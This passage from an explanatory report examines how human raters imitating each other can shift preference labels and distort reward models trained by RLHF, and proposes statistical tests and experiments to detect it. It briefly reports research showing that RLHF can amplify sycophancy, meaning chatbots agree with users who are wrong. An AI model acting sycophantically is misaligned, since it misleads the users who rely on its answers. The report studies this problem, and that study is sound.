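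Blume and colleagues prove that this works under strong assumptions. Raters must correctly anticipate their group's average. The random part of each rater's choice must be independent of everyone else's and unrelated to the measured characteristics of raters and groups. Some of those characteristics must also vary very widely. The method then gives the ratio of J to the amount of random variation, and the threshold depends only on that ratio. The estimate can still be very imprecise if the group's average closely follows its circumstances over the range observed.

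The method fails when an unrecorded influence acts on the whole group. A guideline that would move independent raters from 50% to 70% produces the same aggregate label as a weaker one that would move them only to 55%, if the raters given the weaker guideline also imitate each other with a βJ of 0.8. Someone who doesn't know how strong the guideline was can always attribute the whole shift to it by assuming that J is zero.

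Following the same groups of raters over time separates imitation from a hidden common cause only if that cause stays constant, because comparing each group with its own past removes it. The comparison doesn't remove a cause that changes partway through, such as a new guideline. Timing can also help if raters respond to their group's average label from last week instead of this week's. But the simplest version of this method assumes that random influences don't persist from one week to the next, and the effect of a new chatbot version would persist.

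Raters in a group may also have been similar before they joined it. OpenAI kept raters who agreed with its researchers, so some of their similarity came from selection. Assigning raters to groups at random removes this problem.

### What several equilibria reveal

Imitation strong enough to create several equilibria can produce patterns in the labels that weaker imitation can't. Blume and colleagues call one of these a pattern reversal. It occurs when, across many teams, those judging dangerous requests choose caution less often on average than those judging mild ones. If hidden influences also tend to favour caution where requests are dangerous, weak imitation can't produce this reversal, so many of the teams with dangerous requests must be stuck at a low-caution equilibrium. The absence of a reversal doesn't rule out strong imitation, because the teams may all have settled at the equilibria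 we would expect from their requests.

Imitation can also produce two peaks in the distribution of group averages. Blume and colleagues argue that if hidden influences on otherwise similar groups have a single-peaked distribution, only imitation can produce the second peak. This is true of the groups' log-odds but not always of their averages, because large hidden influences push many averages close to 0% or 100%. If the log-odds are normally distributed around an even split, the averages have two peaks whenever the standard deviation of the log-odds exceeds about 1.4, even without imitation. A developer should therefore look for two peaks in the log-odds.

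Several equilibria also complicate estimation. The same values of h and J can lead to two different shares, so a statistician has to decide how likely each one is before calculating the probability of the data. Some researchers treat the equilibria as equally likely, which Blume and colleagues consider questionable because groups may spend far more time near one than another. Bisin, Moro and Topa avoided this choice in their study of teenage smoking by using each school's observed smoking rate to infer which equilibrium it was in. This is harder with small teams of raters, because chance alone can easily move the observed share by 10 points in an evenly divided team of 50.

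### Other reasons for a sudden shift

Changes to the task are the most obvious alternative to imitation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list revised rating rules, new model versions and changes in vendor policy as events that could make labels shift abruptly, but don't measure their effects. A modest change would be enough to explain Tuesday's labels. If a new chatbot raised the score of cautious answers by 0.85 relative to the alternatives, evenly divided raters would choose caution 70% of the time without any imitation.

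The pool of raters may also change. GlobalLogic's team of raters for Google grew from 25 people to almost 2,000, according to a Guardian report that Casilli reposts in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on shared strain, which they suggest could affect preference labels in two ways. Raters may carry it over from other work, such as labelling violent material, in which case their preferences should change after such assignments. Or distressing prompts may affect them during the preference task, in which case their preferences should drift within a session. They predict that the longer raters are exposed to distressing material, the more they will prefer answers that validate users' feelings unconditionally. They present no data for this hypothesis, and testing it directly requires companies' records on individual raters.

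Raters can also drift when they can't see each other's labels. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect. More than half of this fall happened between the fourth and fifth batches, when the students had end-of-term deadlines. Two of them also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean that they were paying less attention.

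Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as an effect of timing. But the students' labels were much closer together in time in the early batches, when their training was still fresh. Three people who label the same tweet within a minute might also be talking in the same room, which the platform's records wouldn't show.

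A single person's labels can change suddenly. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a common turn of phrase in research papers, one annotator marked 5.6% of recent examples as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a worker who classified images almost perfectly for about 120 of 200 trials and then became much worse. The researchers chose this worker from 2,571 as a clear example of drift, so the case doesn't show how common such changes are.

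People are inconsistent when they judge chatbot answers too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 cases. Individual changes of mind mostly cancel out across many independent raters, but not when a few people supply much of the data, as in *WebGPT*.

The order of items can also affect labels. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three datasets that one item could affect the label a worker gave to the next. After a poor item, for example, a worker might score the next one higher or lower than usual. If all raters see the items in the same order, these effects push their labels in the same direction, which can look like imitation.

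### Raters who use the same AI tool

Raters who secretly use the same AI tool might all start labeling differently overnight if its developer updated it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several people hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said it happened "all the time". Cox doesn't say how many of them compared answers, or what proportion of preference labels came from AI.

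Cox also describes a way imitation could spread. Reviewers who check contractors' work post examples on Slack and ask whether they are AI-generated. One contractor said the answer was usually yes. A reviewer who reads many such replies may become quicker to suspect AI, regardless of the evidence in a particular case.

Experiments show that a shared AI suggestion can move many people's labels in the same direction. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara asked 410 crowdworkers to identify themes in excerpts from community discussions. Workers who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), annotators' agreement with an AI rose from 44% to 72% when they could see its suggestions. Raters who rely on the same tool would resemble the AI agents in De Nobili's simulations,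 which agreed mostly because of a shared bias.

Good records would help a developer investigate Tuesday's shift:

| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| New guideline | Did labels change only among raters who had received it? |
| New chatbot | Do raters still judge a fixed set of old pairs as they did before? |
| Different raters | Did the people who stayed change their labels? |
| Strain or fatigue | Does the change follow each rater's hours and exposure to distressing prompts? |
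| Order of tasks | Does the effect disappear when each rater sees the pairs in a different random order? |
| Shared AI tool | Did labels move towards the tool's own choices? |
| Imitation | Did the change spread between raters who were in contact? |

A common cause and imitation can both contribute to the same shift. If a guideline reached half the team on Tuesday, and the other half changed their labels on Wednesday after talking to the first half, the guideline started the shift and imitation spread it.

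### Birth rates, mobile phones and applause

The main attempt to find imitation-driven shifts in field data relies on the shape of the change. In *Theory of collective opinion shifts* (2005), Michard and Bouchaud studied falling birth rates in Europe, the spread of mobile phones and how applause dies out at concerts. They used the version of the model with fixed private preferences and added a slowly changing outside influence, such as the falling price of phones.

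They rescaled the data so that the total change was the same for every country or audience, then measured how fast behaviour was changing at its peak (the height, h) and how long the rapid change lasted (the width, w). If people decide independently, h should be proportional to 1/w, so halving the width doubles the height. In the model, just below the threshold for jumps, h is proportional to 1/w^(2/3), so halving the width raises the height by only about 59%. Imitation makes the peak sharper, but a smaller part of the total change falls within it.

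The estimated exponents were close to 2/3: 0.71 for birth rates in 12 countries, 0.62 for mobile phones in five countries, and 0.64 for 17 recordings of applause, with margins of error between 0.07 and 0.11. Birth rates and phone ownership changed smoothly, which in the model corresponds to imitation below the threshold. Only the applause included apparent jumps. Two rounds of applause ended in less than a second, too quickly to distinguish from the echo of the room.

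Measurement error weakens the evidence from the exponents. Michard and Bouchaud estimate a typical error of about 20% in their measured heights and widths, and errors in the widths tend to flatten the fitted line. If the true widths varied by about 30% between countries and the errors were independent, a true exponent of 1 would appear as about 0.7, so independent decisions could produce roughly the observed result.

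The causes are also uncertain. Mobile phones become more useful when more people own them, so people may have bought them because others had, without imitating anyone's taste. An audience might stop clapping all at once because a presenter began to speak. Michard and Bouchaud acknowledge that their data are noisy and call for more applause recordings, made under controlled conditions. They also tried the method on crime rates in American states, but the rates rose too similarly to compare.

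To use this method on preference labels, a developer would need many teams that went through the same shift at different speeds. Weekly totals can't show whether a shift took an hour or six days.

### Four statistical signs

Hysteresis is the most distinctive sign of strong imitation, but it can also come from habit. Raters who have spent weeks choosing cautious answers may keep choosing them after they get worse, even if they have never heard from a colleague. Hysteresis can also be hard to see in small groups, because chance may flip the group's majority before conditions reach the tipping point. Ordinary records also rarely include a change in conditions followed by the gradual reversal that would reveal it.

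Groups that settle in two separate clusters are easier to recognise. If 50 independent raters each judge one evenly matched pair, the share choosing a given answer has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points, so about 95% of such groups should fall between 36% and 64%. With βJ at 1.5, groups that see their own tallies should gather near 7% and 93%, with a spread of about 4 points within each cluster. An independent group has about a two in ten million chance of reaching 86% or more for either answer.

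Groups of raters can have two possible outcomes and still form only one cluster. If they all learn the task from the same examples, they may start with the same expectation and end up on the same side. Two clusters can also come from a hidden common cause, for example if half the groups have a supervisor who favours caution.

Weaker imitation can show up as excess variance, meaning that groups differ more than they would if people chose independently. Blume and colleagues describe a study of crime rates by Edward Glaeser, Bruce Sacerdote and José Scheinkman, who modelled a city as a line of people. Some always commit crimes, some never do, and the rest copy the person before them. If half the people copy, the variance between cities is three times as large as it would be without imitation. For groups of 50 raters judging evenly matched pairs, the same increase would raise the standard deviation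 of the share choosing a given response from about 7 percentage points to 12.

Hidden differences between groups could have the same effect. If different supervisors moved their groups' shares by a standard deviation of 10 points, the total standard deviation would also be about 12 points. Larger groups help separate the two explanations. With 200 raters per group, the standard deviation would fall to about 6 points under imitation of this kind, but only to about 11 if the supervisors were responsible. The economist Bryan Graham used a similar comparison of large and small school classes. The comparison assumes that hidden influences vary equally in groups of every size, and Blume and colleagues doubt that this was true of the classes. It also fails when imitation is above the threshold, because large groups can then stay far apart.

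The remaining sign, slow recovery, could in principle warn of a jump before it happens. Suppose βJ is 1.5 and most labels are not cautious, even though at least half of raters would choose caution on their own. When 50% would choose caution on their own and 7% of labels are cautious, about 6% of a small disturbance remains after three rounds in which raters respond to the latest tally. When those shares have risen to 59% and 15%, close to the tipping point, about 45% remains. A developer could check how long labels take to return to normal after an unusual week.

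A group with a βJ just below 1 recovers slowly when opinion is evenly divided, even though it never jumps. A running total can also slow recovery at any level of imitation. An overnight change in the guidelines could cause a jump without warning. Six-week projects would rarely provide enough data to show recovery slowing.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Random assignment would remove most of these ambiguities. A developer could divide 3,000 raters at random into 60 groups of 50 and give them all the same guideline and the same pairs of answers, in a different random order for each rater. Twenty groups would see no tally, 20 would see their own group's tally from the previous round, and 20 would see a fixed tally that another group had produced earlier.

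The fixed tally separates the effect of seeing a majority from the effect of feedback between raters. With βJ at 1.5 and evenly matched answers, raters who always saw a 70% majority for caution would choose caution about 77% of the time and stay there. A group that started at 70% and saw its own changing tally would eventually reach 93%. If both groups rose by the same amount, feedback between raters would not explain the rise.

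The experiment would begin with evenly matched answers. Groups that could see their own tallies would need several rounds to separate, since a group that started at 57% by chance would take about seven rounds to reach 91%. The developer would then improve the cautious answers in small steps until about 65% of raters without a tally preferred them, make them worse until only 35% did, and then improve them again. At each step, the 20 groups without a tally would supply the 1,000 independent labels needed to track private preferences.

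The main explanations lead to different results:

| Explanation | Groups with evenly matched answers | As quality slowly rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| Independent choices | One cluster around 50%, with a standard deviation of 7 points | The same curve in both directions, with or without a tally |
| A common cause affecting everyone | One cluster, perhaps away from 50% | The same shift with or without a tally |
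| Individual habit | One cluster | A loop even in groups without a tally |
| Weak imitation (βJ = 0.8) | One cluster, with a standard deviation of about 11 points in groups that see their own tally | A steeper curve in groups that see their own tally, but no jump |
| Strong imitation (βJ = 1.5) | Clusters near 7% and 93% in groups that see their own tally | Jumps in those groups near a private share of 60% on the way up and 40% on the way down |

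With 50 raters per group, chance would make some groups jump early, so the jumps would be scattered around these values. Twenty groups of each kind would easily be enough to reveal two clusters as far apart as 7% and 93%, but weak imitation would be harder to detect. In a single round, a standard test would detect the difference between standard deviations of 7 and 11 points only a little more than half the time, so the developer would need to combine results from several rounds.

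To test whether ordinary contact has the same effect as an exact tally, the developer could instead give each of another 20 groups its own chat room. If these groups also split into two clusters, raters' conversations could be enough to make preference labels tip. The developer would have to keep supervisors out of the rooms, because a supervisor who answered questions differently in each room could produce the same two clusters.

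## What imitated labels do to a reward model

Imitation can harm a reward model in two ways. If raters copy each other's judgements of individual pairs, the labels contain less information than the same number of independent labels would. If raters copy a convention, such as preferring cautious answers, the reward model learns the convention and applies it to new prompts.

### What a group of raters is worth

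Suppose five raters check which of two answers is factually correct, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time, because the others usually outvote a rater who makes a mistake. With 25 independent raters, it is right about 98% of the time. But if one rater judges and the others copy that answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many raters there are.

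Most groups would fall somewhere in between. Statisticians describe them by their effective number of labels, which is the number of independent labels that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here n is the actual number of labels and ρ is the correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. With ρ at 0.5, five labels count as about 1.7 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ at 0.1 even a million labels count as no more than ten. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula is exact for a simple average only if all judges' errors have the same variance.

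In the Brock–Durlauf model, the loss of information becomes extreme once imitation passes the threshold. An example is groups of 50 raters who judge evenly matched answers and see their own group's tally. When βJ is 0.8, the share choosing a given answer has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points between groups, compared with 7 for independent raters, so each group provides about as much information as 20 independent raters. When βJ is 1.5, the share in each group ends up near 7% or 93%, and each group provides about as much information as 1.3 independent raters.

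Researchers have measured shared errors more thoroughly in AI judges than in human raters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine language models 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The models didn't see each other's answers, so their shared errors had common causes.

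Kohli also estimated that ten human labels per question carried as much information as four to six labels with unrelated errors. The estimate assumes that people labeled each question independently, so the lost information reflects questions that misled many people at once. Imitation would reduce the effective number of labels further.

### Why high agreement can mislead

Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of pairs. If one copies the other, they agree on every pair. A developer who measures quality by agreement would therefore prefer five copied labels to five independent ones, although the independent majority is right more often. A requirement of 90% agreement, like the one for BeaverTails, would reject the independent labels.

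Even unanimous agreement can be weak evidence. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9% of them. Independent judges would have been wrong on fewer than 0.1%. More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped, and one standard method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%.

Imitation can also make a reward model look more accurate in tests if the test labels come from the same raters. Suppose raters are privately divided about evenly between cautious and bold answers, but imitation has pushed the share of labels favouring caution to 93%. A reward model that always prefers caution then agrees with 93% of the test labels. If the raters had judged independently, no reward model could have agreed with more than about half.

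### Random errors

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how many random label errors a reward model can tolerate. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic's early data and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on each version and measured how much higher they scored preferred answers than rejected ones in comparisons left out of training. Wu estimated that swapping 16% of the labels halved this gap for the smaller model, and swapping 33% halved it for the larger one. The original labels already contained errors, so the total error rates were higher.

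The usual accuracy test barely revealed the damage, with the smaller model's accuracy falling by only 4.5 percentage points when 30% of labels were swapped. Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 chatbot answers. With half the labels swapped, a reward model trained on the original labels rated their picks no better than random ones. Yet the damaged models' scores for their own picks kept rising as the number of answers increased.

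The best way to fit a reward model may also depend on how many labels are wrong. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) used an existing reward model in place of human raters and added random errors to between 5% and 38% of the labels, more often on pairs of answers with similar scores. When fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong, the Bradley–Terry model worked better than ordinary classifiers, which learn from each answer separately. At higher error rates, the classifiers worked better.

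These results are relevant to scattered imitation, where raters copy a colleague's mistake on one pair and a different colleague's mistake on the next. If the mistakes favour no particular kind of answer, they look random across thousands of pairs, and the reward model can partly average them out, so the main harm is wasted labels.

The harm would be greater if the errors fell mainly on close pairs, where imitation has the most influence. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the reward signal almost disappeared, while swapping the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. But Wu reversed every label in each group, and imitation would reverse only some, so we can't tell from the experiment how much damage imitation would do.

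Label errors that all favour the same kind of answer can reverse the preference a reward model learns, even when a larger number of random errors would only weaken it. Suppose 60% of labels favour shorter answers. Swapping 30% of all labels at random leaves 54% in favour, so the reward model still learns to prefer shorter answers, though less strongly. If instead 11% of all labels change from favouring the shorter answer to favouring the longer one, only 49% still favour shorter answers, and the reward model learns to prefer longer ones.

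### When a convention becomes a rule

A convention that has tipped produces errors of this second kind. If 93% of labels favour caution even though raters are privately divided, the Bradley–Terry model gives cautious answers a score advantage of about 2.6.

Training the chatbot can then amplify the advantage. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, training multiplies the odds of a cautious answer by exp(Δr/λ), where Δr is its score advantage and λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original chatbot. With λ at 0.5, a chatbot that was cautious half the time becomes cautious more than 99% of the time. Even below the threshold, with βJ at 0.8, imitation turns a private majority of 55% into about 70% of labels, and the chatbot ends up cautious about 84% of the time, compared with 60% without imitation.

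The closest evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that a shared preference among raters for agreeable answers can enter the reward model, and that training the chatbot can then strengthen it. They also tested existing reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. On about 30–40% of these questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the chatbot more sycophantic on that 30–40% and less sycophantic on the rest.

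Shapira and colleagues didn't study imitation. Raters might independently prefer agreeable answers because these seem kinder, or they might pick up the preference from each other. A reward model learns from the labels, so it would learn the same rule in either case.

A systematic shift doesn't require any false labels. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, changed only who judged which chatbot answer, using people's past judgements to predict who would call an answer unsafe. Everyone's judgements were honest, and each person judged the same number of answers as before. In one test, the share of new answers the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 16% to 72%, though in another it rose only from 0% to 5%. Checking individual labels for honesty would not have revealed the cause. It might also miss a convention that tipped through imitation, because raters may sincerely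 believe they are applying the right standard.

A developer can look for labels that push the reward model in an unwanted direction. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated how giving one training label slightly more weight would change the reward model's errors on a trusted set of comparisons. In a set of 15,000 training comparisons, they changed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers or, in a separate test, 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones. Given one changed and one unchanged label, their method rated the changed one as more suspicious about 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% for guessing.

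The method also found errors in Anthropic's original data. Human checkers judged 47 of the 100 labels it rated most suspicious for length to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. To find a tipped convention this way, a developer would need trusted labels from outside the group, because the group's own labels would make the convention look correct. As few as 50 trusted comparisons worked well, but they had to target the right bias. For length, Min and colleagues chose comparisons where the better answer was short.

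### Labels from before and after a jump

Developers often pool labels from several weeks without telling the reward model when raters made them. Suppose imitation is above the threshold and the share of labels favouring caution jumps from 15% to 96% during a project with six equal weekly batches. If the jump comes halfway through, the pooled share is about 56%, which matches neither period. If it comes after the first week, the pooled share is more than 80%, and if it comes after the fifth, it is less than 30%. The timing of the jump therefore affects what the reward model learns, even though the quality of the answers hasn't changed.

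With more than two kinds of answer, pooling labels from before and after a jump can also rank first an answer that was never the raters' favourite. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when something unrecorded affects the labels, such as their date, the standard fit ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. Suppose raters initially rank full help highest, followed by help with a short warning, help with a long warning, and a refusal. After a jump, they rank refusals first and full help last, but still prefer short warnings to long ones. If half the labels come from each period, help with a short warning wins two-thirds of its comparisons, while full help and refusals each win half, so the reward model scores the short warning highest.

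Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer. On Anthropic's data, which combines helpfulness and harmlessness labels, this approach revealed where the two goals conflicted. It might also reveal that labels from different weeks conflict, but it wouldn't show which to trust. Separating the weeks wouldn't recover raters' private preferences either. In this example, about 60% of raters privately prefer caution at the time of the jump, so both 15% and 96% are misleading.

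### Recording a blind first judgement

The simplest remedy is to ask raters for a label before they discuss a pair or see anyone else's choice, and for another afterwards. The majority vote on the first labels is then as accurate as it would be with independent raters, even if everyone later gives in to one colleague. If the discussion corrects mistakes, the second labels may be better still. The developer can compare the two sets to see how much the labels changed after discussion, but not whether raters changed their minds because of good arguments or pressure to agree.

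Discussion has benefits worth keeping. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) reports that combining the conclusions from several separate small-group debates reduced errors on general-knowledge questions. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) describes earlier findings that individual answers also became more accurate after such debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a study in which one minute of discussion was enough to improve a group's combined answer. But these benefits mostly concern questions with correct answers, so they may not extend to matters of taste.

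Keeping the groups small and separate also limits the damage from imitation. If 50 raters form ten groups of five, their labels are worth at least ten independent ones, even if everyone in each group copies one person. If all 50 are in a single group, their labels could be worth barely more than one independent label.

The first label has to be recorded because raters may not remember what they originally chose. Wu asked 50 people to compare chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it, and they objected in only 18.

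A blind first label preserves a rater's initial judgement but doesn't prevent imitation afterwards. In the quiz experiments by Mori and colleagues, students answered alone first, and many still followed the tally. Raters may also carry a convention from one discussion into their next blind judgement. To measure private preferences over a whole project, a developer would therefore need some randomly chosen raters who never join the discussions.

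Collecting two labels takes more time, but a developer could do it for only a sample of questions, such as a shared pool like the one in OpenAI's summarisation project. No published study appears to have tested the method with RLHF raters. The developer would also have to decide which labels to train on. The first may be better for questions about what people privately prefer, and the second for factual questions. Using both as if they were independent would count the same rater's opinion twice.
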